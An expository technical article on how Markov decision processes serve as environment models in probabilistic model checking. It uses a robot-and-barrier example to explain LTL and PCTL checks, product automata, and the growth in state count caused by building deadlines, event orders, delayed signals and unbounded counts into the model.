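# Markov decision processes as environment models: what they can and cannot say about time when agents are verified

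## What is a Markov decision process, and how is a temporal property checked on it?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state in separate steps. Each state has a set of available actions, and the chosen action determines the probability of each possible next state. Planning, optimal control, reinforcement learning and probabilistic model checking all build on MDPs. In probabilistic model checking, a program explores every state of the model and computes how likely the system is to meet a requirement. This computation covers every possible run, whereas a simulation estimates the probability from a sample of runs.

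Verifying an agent this way, whether a delivery robot or a piece of software, requires a model of the world around it, because the agent's success depends on how the world responds. When the world is uncertain, that model is often an MDP. The requirements are mostly about time. For example, the robot must never hit the barrier, must reach the door within twenty steps, and must collect the parcel before delivering it. Facts about the world often have the same form, such as that a barrier opens within three steps of a request, or that a driver eventually releases the brake. Checking a temporal requirement on an MDP is routine, and good tools exist for it, but building a temporal fact about the world into an MDP is a different and harder task. The two are easy to confuse because the same formulas express both.

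### States, actions and labels

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, a tutorial by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, defines a labelled MDP with five parts: a finite set of states $S$, an initial state, a finite set of actions, a transition function $\delta$ and a labelling function $L$. For a state $s$ and an action $a$, $\delta(s,a)$ is a probability distribution over next states. If $\delta(s,a)$ is undefined, $a$ is not available in $s$, but every state has at least one available action, so the model can always take another step. $L$ gives each state a set of atomic propositions, which are short facts that hold in it, such as "open" or "collision". Requirements are written in terms of these propositions.

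For example, a delivery robot in front of an automatic barrier can be modeled with three states. In *idle*, the robot has not asked for anything. In *waiting*, it has asked, but the barrier is still down. In *open*, the barrier is up. Each state's label is its name.

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| idle | stay | idle, with probability 1 |
| idle | request | waiting, with probability 1 |
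| waiting | wait | open with probability 0.5, waiting with probability 0.5 |
| open | cross | idle, with probability 1 (the barrier drops behind the robot) |

A path is an infinite sequence of the model's states and actions in which every step has positive probability. One path starts idle, request, waiting, wait, waiting, wait, open, cross, idle. On another, the robot stays idle forever.

The word "Markov" refers to the Markov property, a restriction on $\delta$ under which the distribution over next states depends only on the present state and action. A robot that has waited ten steps has the same 0.5 chance of seeing the barrier open at the next step as a robot that has just arrived. That may be a fair description of a barrier that opens when a distracted guard looks up, but it is a poor description of one whose motor takes a fixed time to start. To make the past matter, a modeller has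 to include it in the state, which makes the model larger.

### Chance, choice and policies

An MDP contains two kinds of uncertainty, probability and choice. Probability covers uncertainty that the modeller can quantify. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, give an unreliable actuator, a failing component and deliberate randomisation as sources of it. Choice covers everything that the model leaves open without a number. According to Forejt and colleagues, this may be the behaviour of an unknown component, the order in which parallel processes take their turns, or a part of the system too complicated to model in detail. It may also be the set of options open to a controller. Křetínský's lecture course *Quantitative Verification* (2021) sorts these uses by whether we control the choice. The robot's designer controls whether the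 robot requests, but not the order in which a network delivers messages.

A policy resolves the choices between actions. It is a function from the finite path so far to a distribution over the actions available in the path's last state. The literature also calls it a scheduler, strategy or adversary, often depending on whether the author treats the choices as helpful or hostile. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. A finite-memory policy also has a finite set of modes. It updates its mode at every step and selects an action based on the mode and the current state. Policies may randomize, and one that never does is called deterministic.

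Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which every step is purely probabilistic. An event has a single probability only once the policy is fixed. Across all policies the probability can vary, and model checkers compute its minimum and maximum. Kwiatkowska and Parker distinguish verification, where the requirement must hold under all policies, from synthesis, where the task is to find a policy under which it holds. The computation is nearly the same in both cases. To verify that a robot reaches the door with probability at least 0.9, a model checker computes the minimum over policies and compares it with 0.9. To find a policy that meets the requirement, it computes the maximum and keeps the policy that attains it.

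Whether the maximum or the minimum probability is the worst case depends on who makes the choices and whether the event is welcome. According to Křetínský, the maximum probability of reaching a bad state is the worst case if we don't control the choices, while the minimum is the best case if we do. On the barrier model, the probability of ever reaching *open* from *idle* has maximum 1 and minimum 0, with the minimum coming from the policy that stays idle forever. A verifier checking a particular robot program would not take this 0 as a result about that program. The program makes the robot's choices, so the verifier writes it into the model, which rules out the policy of staying idle forever. An MDP cannot minimise over the world's choices while maximising over the robot's, because a single policy makes all of them. That requires a stochastic game, in which several players choose.

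### Two languages for temporal requirements

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single paths. An LTL formula is true or false of one infinite run, and it consists of labels, the usual "and", "or", "not" and "implies", and a few temporal operators. $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ that it holds eventually, $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ that it always holds, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, and that $\psi$ does at some point hold. Some sentences about the barrier:

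- $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\text{open})$: whenever the robot waits, the barrier eventually opens.
- $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{open}$: the barrier opens again and again, without end.
- $\neg\text{open}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{waiting}$: the barrier stays down until the robot has asked, and the robot does ask.
- $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open})$: whenever the robot waits, the barrier opens within three steps.

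The step bound in the last formula is shorthand and adds no expressive power. Kwiatkowska and Parker point out that a bounded operator unfolds into nested uses of "next": open now, or at the next step, or at the one after, and so on up to the bound. Applying LTL to an MDP means putting a probability bound on the whole formula. For example, $\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.9}[\psi]$ holds in a state if, under every policy, a path from that state satisfies $\psi$ with probability at least 0.9.

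A formula of probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is true or false in a given state. For example, $\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.8}[\mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open}]$ is true in a state from which the barrier opens within three steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever the policy. Each $\mathsf{P}$ takes exactly one temporal operator, so $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{open}$ under a single $\mathsf{P}$ is not a PCTL formula, but PCTL formulas can be nested. In an example that Forejt and colleagues take from case studies, a system that is down must recover with probability 1, and a recovery counts only if the probability of then running for 100 time units without going down again is above 0.99. An LTL formula cannot contain a probability in this way. In the same tutorial, they warn that nested formulas can be subtle, because each $\mathsf{P}$ covers all policies separately, and the worst policy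 for the outer part need not be the worst for the inner part.

Temporal properties also differ in how they can fail. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. Forejt and colleagues define this precisely using bad prefixes, which are finite sequences that violate the property however they continue. "A system failure never occurs" and "event A always occurs before event B" are safety properties. A deadline such as "the barrier opens within three steps" is also a safety property, even though it requires something good to happen, because four consecutive *waiting* states violate it whatever follows. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run is enough to show a violation. For example, "the barrier eventually opens" may still come true after a thousand steps of waiting.

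A liveness property can hold on an MDP with probability 1 and still fail on some path. The barrier model contains a path on which the robot waits forever. The robot waits through the first $n$ steps with probability $0.5^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the infinite path has probability zero and the barrier opens with probability 1. Any fixed positive chance of opening at each step would give the same result.

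### A PCTL check, step by step

A PCTL model checker works through a formula from the inside out. For each subformula it computes the set of states where the subformula holds, and then treats that set as a new label. Conjunction is intersection and negation is complement, so all the work is in the $\mathsf{P}$ operator. For the bounded formula $\mathsf{F}^{\leq k}\,\text{open}$, let $x_k(s)$ be the minimum probability, over all policies, of reaching *open* from state $s$ within $k$ steps. Then

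$$x_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is open} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not open and } k = 0 \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s') \cdot x_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The minimum probability with $k$ steps left comes from taking the worst available action and averaging the values for $k-1$ steps over the states it leads to. For maximum probabilities, one replaces min with max.

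In *waiting* there is only one action, so the minimum and maximum are equal. With no steps left, the value is 0. With one step left, it is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0 = 0.5$. With two, it is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.75$, and with three, it is $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 0.75 = 0.875$. From *idle*, the request uses up a step, and a policy may never make the request.

| Steps allowed | From waiting | From idle, best policy | From idle, worst policy |
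|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0 |

So $\mathsf{P}_{\geq 0.8}[\mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open}]$ holds in *waiting* and in *open*, and fails in *idle*. If the threshold were 0.9, the formula would also fail in *waiting*, unless the bound allowed a fourth step, which would raise the probability to 0.9375.

The LTL formula $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open})$ requires every request on a path to meet the deadline, whereas 0.875 is the probability that a single request does. If a robot keeps making requests, each with a 1 in 8 chance of a late opening, the probability that none is late is $0.875^{10}$, about 0.26, after ten requests and 0 over an infinite run. A robot that never makes a request satisfies the formula with probability 1, since it never waits. A requirement written in English,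 such as "the barrier opens within three steps", does not settle which of these two properties its author meant.

Without a step bound, the checker repeats the same recursion until the values settle, a method called value iteration. It usually starts by searching the model's graph for states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This search only needs to know which transitions are possible, not how probable they are. The values for the other states are approximate. Iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a set threshold in a round, but this does not guarantee that the error is below the threshold. In a four-state example, Forejt and colleagues use a threshold of 0.001, and iteration stops after 23 rounds. The computed value is 0.74849 and the true value is 0.75, an error of about 0.0015. Linear programming gives exact answers but does not scale to large models.

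Deadlines also affect the kind of policy needed. If the aim is to reach a target eventually, some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal. With a step bound, the policy may have to count steps, because the best action in a state can depend on how many remain. Kwiatkowska and Parker give the example of a robot on a grid of six cells that has to reach a goal within three steps. If it arrives in a certain cell with two steps left, it should go east, along a route that succeeds with probability 0.9. If it arrives in the same cell with one step left, the eastern route is too long and it should go west.

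### An LTL check, step by step

The recursion above is not enough for LTL, because whether a formula such as "visit A, then B" holds depends on what has already happened, and the states of the MDP may not record that. The standard method adds the missing information to the state.

Suppose there is a yard with a junction behind the barrier. The robot can drive from the junction to depot A, where it collects a parcel, or to door B, where it delivers the parcel. Both roads lead back to the junction, and nothing in the yard is random. The requirement is $\mathsf{F}(A \wedge \mathsf{F}\,B)$, which means that the robot is at A at some point and is at B at that point or later.

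The first step turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the labels along a path. For "A, then B", three states are enough: $q_0$ for "A not yet visited", $q_1$ for "A visited, B still to come" and $q_2$ for "done". Reading A moves the automaton from $q_0$ to $q_1$, reading B moves it from $q_1$ to $q_2$, and every other label leaves its state unchanged. Other formulas, such as "from some point on, always open", can depend on the whole infinite path, so no finite part of the path is enough to show that they hold. The usual choice is therefore a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has a list of pairs of sets of states. It accepts a path if, for at least one pair, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second set infinitely often. "A, then B" needs only one pair, with the empty set first and $\{q_2\}$ second.

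The checker then runs the automaton alongside the MDP in a product whose states are pairs of an MDP state and an automaton state. For example, (junction, $q_0$) is the junction before the pick-up, and (junction, $q_1$) is the same junction with the parcel on board. When the robot moves, the MDP state changes according to $\delta$, and the automaton state changes according to the label the automaton reads. Because the automaton is deterministic, each path of the MDP corresponds to exactly one path of the product, and the probabilities stay the same. In the yard example, the robot can reach seven of the nine pairs. For instance, it can never be at A while the automaton is still in $q_0$.

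The product is also an MDP, and the checker looks for its end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of their actions, in which a policy can stay forever and move from any state to any other. *Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) restates two earlier results about end components. Once inside one, a policy can stay there and use every one of its state-action pairs infinitely often, with probability 1. Under any policy, the run ends up in some end component with probability 1. The long-run behaviour of an MDP is therefore the behaviour of its end components, so the checker only has to sort them into accepting and non-accepting ones. An end component is accepting if, for some Rabin pair, it contains a state from the second set and none from the first.

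The remaining step is a reachability problem, because the maximum probability of satisfying the formula equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component of the product. The recursion used in the PCTL check computes this probability. The same method gives the minimum, which is 1 minus the maximum probability of satisfying the negated formula. In an example on Kwiatkowska and Parker's six-cell grid, the robot must avoid a hazard forever and visit a goal infinitely often. The accepting end component consists of two neighbouring cells between which the robot can move back and forth forever. The best policy reaches them with probability 0.1, so the maximum probability of satisfying the formula is 0.1.

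Safety properties are simpler to check because they don't require finding end components. The automaton only has to recognise bad prefixes, so an ordinary finite automaton with an error state is enough. The probability of satisfying the property is 1 minus the probability of reaching the error state in the product.

### Why the policy needs memory

To satisfy "A, then B", a policy must turn towards A on one visit to the junction and towards B on a later visit. A memoryless deterministic policy always turns the same way there, so it succeeds with probability 0. A robot that tosses a coin at each visit to the junction reaches A and later B with probability 1, though it may make unnecessary trips. But suppose the requirement also forbids visiting B before A, because the robot should not go to the door without a parcel. A memoryless policy that turns towards A with probability $p$ then succeeds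 with probability exactly $p$ if $p$ is below 1, and with probability 0 if $p = 1$, because the robot never goes to B. No memoryless policy can therefore meet this requirement with probability 1, but a policy with one bit of memory can.

The product removes this difficulty because the junction appears there as separate states, (junction, $q_0$) and (junction, $q_1$). A memoryless policy can therefore turn towards A in one and towards B in the other. The checker finds such a policy and translates it into a finite-memory policy on the original MDP, with one mode for each automaton state. The robot keeps track of the automaton state as it moves and uses it to choose which way to turn at the junction.

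The memory has moved from the policy into the state. A modeller can also make the environment's behaviour depend on past events by recording those events in the state.

### What the checks cost

The PCTL algorithms run in time polynomial in the size of the model and linear in the size of the formula. Forejt and colleagues note that the running time becomes exponential in the size of the formula if that size includes the binary digits of the step bounds. A bound of a million, for example, takes twenty binary digits to write and a million rounds to compute.

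The running time of value iteration depends on both the size of the model and the number of rounds the values take to converge. On a 2.53 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory, it took 2.3 seconds to check a property of a wireless network protocol with about 1.6 million states. It took more than ten minutes for a randomised consensus protocol with 166,016 states, about a tenth as many, because it needed over 90,000 rounds.

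LTL checking takes time polynomial in the size of the model and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, because in the worst case even the smallest deterministic automaton for the formula has doubly exponentially many states. The formulas people write are short, and Forejt and colleagues observe that the formula and automaton are usually much smaller than the MDP. Still, the automaton multiplies the state space, so an automaton with 200 states can turn a model with a million states into a product with 200 million.

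Checking that a PCTL formula holds under all policies is easy, as above. But it is undecidable whether an arbitrary PCTL formula holds under some single policy that stays fixed throughout the nested parts. The question becomes decidable if all the probability bounds in the formula are 0 or 1, though the policy may then need infinite memory.

Much recent work tries to shrink the automaton. Nondeterministic automata, which may have several possible moves on the same label and accept a path if some sequence of moves succeeds, are often far smaller than deterministic ones. However, choosing the right move can require knowing the future. For example, the sentence "at the next step the barrier is either open or still down" is true on every path. An automaton for it could have two first moves, one that leads to acceptance if the barrier opens and another that does so if it stays down. One of these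 moves is right for each path, so the automaton accepts the correct set of paths. In the product with the barrier model, however, the policy has to pick a move before it is determined whether the barrier opens. It picks correctly half the time, so the product yields 0.5 for a property whose probability is 1.

Some nondeterministic automata never cause this error. An automaton is good for MDPs if, for every MDP, the best probability in the product equals the true best probability (*Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata*, 2022). The policy can then make the automaton's moves as extra actions without lowering the best probability. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits Moshe Vardi with the 1985 remark that a limited form of nondeterminism is enough for probabilistic model checking.

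Weinhuber and colleagues reduce such automata further. They apply a minimisation procedure from game theory to an automaton that is good for MDPs, which gives a smaller automaton that makes its remaining choices at random. They tried this on formulas from more than eight published sources. One family of formulas, from a communication protocol, includes a deadline. Whenever a sender transmits a message, an acknowledgement must go out at some point and arrive within $n$ steps. For $n = 8$, the reduction shrank the automaton produced by the translation tool Owl from 261 states to 21. The automata for other formulas shrank less, and some of Owl's did not shrink at all, including those for a pattern in which $b$ must follow $a$ after exactly $n$ steps, infinitely often.

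They use a different method for that pattern. A deterministic automaton must record whether $a$ held at each of the last $n$ steps, which takes about $2^n$ states. Owl's automaton for $n = 10$ has 1,024 states, both before and after reduction. A nondeterministic automaton can pick one occurrence of $a$, count $n$ steps, check whether $b$ holds, and start again if it does not. A bad pick does no harm, because picks only need to succeed infinitely often. The direct construction gives 11 states. It works for all formulas of the form "infinitely often $\varphi$" where finitely many steps suffice to confirm $\varphi$, and the automaton's size is singly exponential in the formula in the worst case. For LTL in general, the worst case is still doubly exponential.

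### Requirements and environment assumptions

Checking a requirement takes the MDP as given and does not change it. The checker uses the product only for that requirement, and the barrier in the original model still opens with probability 0.5 at each step.

Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the barrier opens within three steps of every request. This guarantee is the formula $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open})$ from the list above. If the formula is a requirement, the verifier can check it on the three-state model, which gives 0.875 for a single request. If it is instead taken as a fact about the world, it is an environment assumption, a property that the verifier takes the world to have while examining the agent. Checking the formula then shows that the model contradicts the assumption but does not correct the model, which still assigns probability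 1/8 to a delay that the manufacturer rules out. A robot that can wait at most three steps would therefore fail one request in eight on this model and none at the real barrier.

An assumption can be built into the model, whose states and transitions must then change until no path violates the guarantee, or it can be stated separately as a condition on the result. Forejt and colleagues describe a precise version of the second option, the assume-guarantee triple, which consists of an assumption with a probability, a component, and a guarantee with a probability. The triple means that whenever the component is part of a system that satisfies the assumption with at least the first probability, that system satisfies the guarantee with at least the second.

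Their example has a controller that should send a machine a warning and then a shutdown command, but omits the warning with probability 0.2. A machine that receives the command without a warning has a 10% chance of failing to shut down properly. They analyze the machine without the controller, assuming that the warning comes before the command with probability at least 0.8, and conclude that the machine avoids the failure with probability at least 0.98. They then verify the assumption separately on a model of the controller. This last step is often impossible when the assumption is about the world outside an agent. For example, the guarantee about the barrier comes from a manual, and there is no second model to verify it on.

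The method works for the machine because its model leaves open whether a warning or a command arrives first, and the assumption restricts the policies that resolve this choice. In the barrier model, the timing is probabilistic and no policy can influence it. Any robot that ever makes a request has a positive chance of a late opening, so only policies that never make a request satisfy the manufacturer's guarantee with probability 1. A triple with this assumption would therefore cover only the idle robot. A temporal assumption can be added to an MDP only if it restricts choices the MDP leaves open, so the verifier has to rebuild the model if it already assigns probabilities to those outcomes.

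## What does it cost to build an order of events or a deadline into an MDP?

In principle, a modeller can build an order of events or a deadline into an MDP by recording enough of the past in the state. A process that unfolds in steps has the Markov property if its state is its whole history, because the history contains everything the next step could depend on. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) writes the set of histories at time $t$ as $S^{t+1} \times A^t \times \mathbb{R}^t$, with an entry for every state visited, action taken and reward received. Forejt and colleagues use the same method for policies with memory, so the Markov chain that such a policy produces has whole finite paths as its states.

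Even the three-state barrier model has 351 different histories of ten steps from *idle*, 97,229 of twenty steps, and infinitely many over all lengths, so a finite model has to merge histories. Two histories can share a state if they end with the same labels and available actions, and if every later sequence of actions gives the same probabilities for what follows. If this leaves finitely many groups of histories, the groups can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. The number of states needed to record a temporal fact therefore depends on how many groups it keeps apart, which can be few even if the fact concerns events far in the past.

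Time itself is an example. The same 2025 paper notes that an MDP whose probabilities change over time becomes an ordinary one if each state is paired with its time step. An infinite run has infinitely many such pairs. But if the barrier's behaviour depends only on the time of day, and each step lasts a minute, the clock can restart at midnight, so it needs only 1,440 values.

### A deadline

The three-state model violates the manufacturer's three-step guarantee, and changing the opening probability cannot fix this without removing all variation in the opening time. If the barrier opens at each step with probability $p$ while the robot waits, it takes more than three steps with probability $(1-p)^3$. This is one in a million for $p = 0.99$, but it is positive for every $p$ below 1. At $p = 1$ the guarantee holds, but the barrier always opens at the first step.

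The remedy is to count the steps. The single *waiting* state becomes three:

| State | Action | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| idle | stay | idle, with probability 1 |
| idle | request | waiting-1, with probability 1 |
| waiting-1 | wait | open with probability 0.5, waiting-2 with probability 0.5 |
| waiting-2 | wait | open with probability 0.5, waiting-3 with probability 0.5 |
| waiting-3 | wait | open, with probability 1 |
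| open | cross | idle, with probability 1 |

All three waiting states are labelled "waiting", so the formula $\mathsf{G}(\text{waiting} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}^{\leq 3}\,\text{open})$ keeps its meaning. It now holds on every path. The model still has the Markov property, because the counter is part of the current state.

A deadline of $k$ steps takes $k$ waiting states, and no design uses fewer if the longest permitted delay can happen. When the barrier takes the full $k$ steps, the robot passes through $k$ waiting states in a row. These must all be different, because if two were the same, the robot could repeat the loop between them with positive probability, and the barrier would open too late. The count also depends on the length of a step, so a three-second deadline takes three waiting states if a step lasts a second, and 3,000 if it lasts a millisecond.

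The manufacturer never supplied the two probabilities of 0.5 in the table. The guarantee limits the delay but doesn't specify how likely each delay is. With the table's probabilities, a robot that gives up after two steps fails on a quarter of its requests, but it would fail on all of them if the barrier always took three steps, which the guarantee also allows. A modeller who doesn't know the probabilities can give *waiting-1* and *waiting-2* two actions each, one that opens the barrier and one that keeps it down, and leave only the opening action in *waiting-3*. The model still has five states. With the robot's program written into the model, the failure probability now ranges from 0 to 1 depending on the policy, and the guarantee doesn't justify a narrower range.

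### Many deadlines at once

One barrier requires only two extra states, but the state counts of separate components multiply. If $n$ barriers run independently and any of them can be waiting while the others do something else, the model needs a state for every combination, or $5^n$ states.

| Barriers | Without deadlines, $3^n$ | Deadline of 3 steps, $5^n$ | Deadline of 10 steps, $12^n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
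| 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 25 | 144 |
| 5 | 243 | 3,125 | 248,832 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 9,765,625 | 61,917,364,224 |

Storing one eight-byte number per state takes 78 megabytes for the 9,765,625 states, which an ordinary laptop can hold, and 495 gigabytes for the 62 billion states. There are more transitions than states. A single barrier with a three-step deadline has eight possible transitions, so ten barriers that all move at every step have $8^{10}$, more than a billion.

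This growth comes from timers that run at the same time. If a single robot uses all ten barriers and never makes a request at one before it has crossed the previous one, at least nine barriers are idle at any time. Leaving aside the robot's position, the model has 41 reachable states, one with every barrier idle and four for each barrier in use. If the barriers are independent, a question about one of them can be answered using only its five states. The full product is necessary when something connects the barriers, such as a robot that sends several requests ahead and picks its route according to which barrier opens first.

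### An order of events

Now suppose the barrier never opens before the robot asks. A model with only two states, *down* and *up*, cannot encode this order, because *down* is the same state before and after the robot asks. The modeller adds one bit that records whether the robot has asked. Of the four combinations, "up, not asked" is unreachable, so three states remain.

The three-state barrier model already contains such a bit, because *idle* and *waiting* differ only in whether a request is pending. The bit resets when the robot crosses, so every opening needs a new request. If the requirement is only that the barrier stays closed until the first request, the bit never resets once it is set. The English sentence fits both readings, and both require one bit.

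A modeller can record whether an event has happened by adding an indicator variable to the state. This at most doubles the number of states, however long ago the event took place. Brafman and De Giacomo (2019) give everyday examples in *Regular Decision Processes*: a robot is more likely to get into a restricted area if it obtained permission at some point in the past, and a traveller is less likely to catch mumps on a flight if they have had it before.

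Their most detailed example is a winter road. If the temperature fell below zero after rain and has not risen above 2°C since, a car that drives from A to B arrives damaged with probability 0.1 and gets stuck, also damaged, with probability 0.1. If it has rained and stayed cold without such a freeze, both probabilities drop to 0.01. Although the freeze may have happened yesterday or a month ago, the state needs only three memory values to track it: "the road is icy", "it rained at the last step and the road is not icy yet" and "neither".

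Tracking several facts about order can require few extra states or many. If ten checks must happen in a fixed order, the model only has to record how many are complete, which takes eleven values. If they can happen in any order but must all precede the opening, the model has to record which ones are complete, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ values. *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (2021) describes a case between these, in which a robot's move out of a cell depends on the cell it came from. On a grid with four directions of movement, this multiplies the number of states by at most four.

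### A delayed signal

So far, the number of memory values has stayed modest because most details of the past could be discarded, but a fixed delay does not allow this. Suppose the robot has a button and at every step either presses it or leaves it alone. The barrier is up if the robot pressed the button exactly $n$ steps ago, and down otherwise. In LTL the rule is $\mathsf{G}(\text{press} \leftrightarrow \mathsf{X}^n\,\text{open})$, where $\mathsf{X}^n$ stands for $n$ uses of "next". For $n = 20$, the formula fits on one line.

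Any MDP that follows this rule under every policy has at least $2^n$ states. Suppose two histories differ in the signal the robot sent $j$ steps ago, where $j$ is between 1 and $n$. The barrier repeats that signal $n - j$ steps from now, so at that moment it must be up after one history and down after the other. The robot can't change this, because any new signal takes $n$ steps to arrive. If the histories could both lead to the same state, the Markov property would give the barrier the same probability of being up at that moment, but that probability must be 1 after one history and 0 after the other. Histories with different last $n$ signals therefore always lead to different states, and the robot can send $2^n$ different sequences of $n$ signals.

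$2^n$ states are also enough. The state stores the last $n$ signals, the oldest of which gives the barrier's present position, and at each step the model drops the oldest and adds the newest. A delay of ten steps therefore takes 1,024 states, and one of twenty takes 1,048,576. A delay of thirty steps takes more than a billion, while a deadline of thirty steps takes only thirty waiting states.

To know whether it rained within the last $n$ days, one has to remember only how long ago it last rained, which takes $n + 1$ values. Knowing every day whether it rained exactly $n$ days ago takes more memory, because one has to remember whether it rained on each day in between. A deadline is like the first case if one opening can answer all pending requests, since one then has to remember only the age of the oldest request.

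Brafman and De Giacomo discuss $k$-order MDPs, in which the next state depends on the last $k$ states. They call these models impractical for large $k$ because the equivalent ordinary MDP is exponential in $k$. A $k$-order MDP can describe the delayed signal, but no $k$ is large enough for the winter road, because the freeze may have happened more than $k$ steps ago. The road needs three memory values and the signal needs $2^n$, so the number of steps back to the relevant event is a poor guide to how many memory values a model needs.

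The small automaton that Weinhuber and colleagues built for a similar requirement does not help here because it may ignore most occurrences of the signal, while a model of the barrier must respond correctly to every one.

### A count without a limit

Suppose several robots share the barrier and each request allows one opening. Requests may accumulate while the barrier is down, and the barrier may later open several times in a row to serve them. The MDP must encode the fact that openings never outnumber requests.

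This requirement is easy to satisfy on its own. The three-state model satisfies it by requiring a new request for every opening, and a barrier that never opens satisfies it too. But no finite MDP can satisfy it while also allowing the barrier to open for every outstanding request, however many there are.

To prove this, suppose an MDP with $N$ states models the behaviour correctly. Take $N + 1$ runs with $0, 1, \dots, N$ requests respectively, in which the barrier has not opened yet. There are only $N$ states, so by the pigeonhole principle two of these runs, with $i$ and $j$ requests and $i < j$, end in the same state. After $j$ requests, $j$ openings in a row must be possible. They start from the shared state, so they are also possible after only $i$ requests, and then openings outnumber requests.

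LTL has the same limit, because every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton and the same argument applies to the automaton's states. Brafman and De Giacomo run into this limit with a coffee robot that earns a reward if it has served exactly as many cups as people requested. Their rules about the past can express only what regular expressions can, and this condition requires a context-free language, as does checking that brackets are correctly nested.

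Richer models can represent such facts. *Branching-time model checking of one-counter processes* (2009) defines one-counter MDPs, which have a finite set of control locations and a counter that can grow without bound. The next move is chosen at some locations and random at others. Each step changes the counter by at most one, and there are separate transitions for when the counter is zero and when it is positive. In a model of the barrier, each request adds one to the counter, each opening subtracts one, and the barrier can open only when the counter is positive.

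A pushdown automaton has a stack in place of the counter, so it can also record an order. It can model, for example, a dead-end lane that robots of different types enter one by one and must leave in reverse order. Forejt, Jančar and colleagues (2012), in *Bisimilarity of Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, study a version with both random and nondeterministic transitions, which includes probabilistic one-counter automata as a subclass. They prove that an algorithm can decide whether two such systems are bisimilar, which roughly means that each can match the other's behaviour step by step.

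Some systems with infinitely many states can still be verified. In *Model Checking Probabilistic Pushdown Automata*, Esparza, Kučera and Mayr prove that algorithms exist to decide whether a property holds with probability 1 and to compare its probability with a given bound, for a class of properties that includes all of LTL. These automata have random transitions but no choice of actions, so they extend Markov chains, not MDPs.

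Software lags behind the theory. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) surveys the available programs. The three that took part in the category for infinite-state models, INFAMY, SEQUAIA and STAMINA, work on continuous-time Markov chains, which again have no choices. They are mainly used in biochemistry, where a state lists the number of molecules of each kind. INFAMY and STAMINA explore only part of the infinite state space and extend that part as needed.

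In many applications a finite count is enough. If the barrier's controller can store at most 100 requests and ignores the rest, a counter from 0 to 100 describes it exactly. If the queue has no known limit, the modeller can stop counting at 100 and from then on make opening or staying down a nondeterministic choice. This adds behaviour that the real barrier may not have. A guarantee that holds under all policies in the larger model still holds for the real barrier, but the verifier may reject a safe robot.

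### Short descriptions of large models

Nobody writes out ten million states by hand. The manual of PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, describes a language in which a model consists of variables and guarded commands. A guard is a condition on the variables, and the rest of the command gives the possible changes with their probabilities. Let `s` be 0 for *idle*, 1 for *waiting* and 2 for *open*. The deadline then takes one new variable and two commands for waiting, where the three-state model has one:

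```
c : [1..3] init 1;
[wait] s=1 & c<3 -> 0.5:(s'=2)&(c'=1) + 0.5:(c'=c+1);
[wait] s=1 & c=3 -> (s'=2)&(c'=1);
```

The modeller can change the deadline from 3 steps to 300 by typing a few more digits, which answers the complaint that deadlines are hard to express in an MDP. But the state space still grows, and the short text makes the growth easy to overlook. The commands above set `c` back to 1 when the barrier opens. If the modeller reset it only at the next request, the barrier would behave identically, but *open* and *idle* would each exist in three copies, one for every old value of `c`. The model would then have nine states instead of five, and ten such barriers would have 3.5 billion states instead of 9.8 million.

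The effort of writing a fact and the number of states it creates grow at different rates:

| Fact | What the modeller writes | Memory values needed |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier opens within $k$ steps of a request | one counter with upper limit $k$ | $k$ |
| The barrier never opens before the first request | one Boolean variable | 2 |
| The barrier repeats a signal after $n$ steps | $n$ Boolean variables, each copying its neighbour | $2^n$ |
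| Openings never outnumber requests, and requests can pile up without limit | one integer variable with no upper limit | infinitely many |

The last row is as easy to write as the first. PRISM accepts unbounded integers for methods that do not explore the whole state space, such as statistical model checking, which simulates sample runs. Its explicit engine, which lists states one by one, accepts them only if the model can reach finitely many states. A model whose count of unanswered requests can grow forever does not meet this condition.

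Brafman and De Giacomo extend the idea of a short description by letting the modeller write rules about the past directly. In their regular decision processes, each rule consists of a formula about the history, an action, and a probability distribution over the action's effects. After any history, at most one rule may apply to each action. A program compiles the rules into an ordinary MDP by the product construction, but here the automata determine the transition probabilities. The resulting MDP has the same possible runs with the same probabilities. As Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) write in *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, these models are more succinct than finite MDPs but have the same expressive power.

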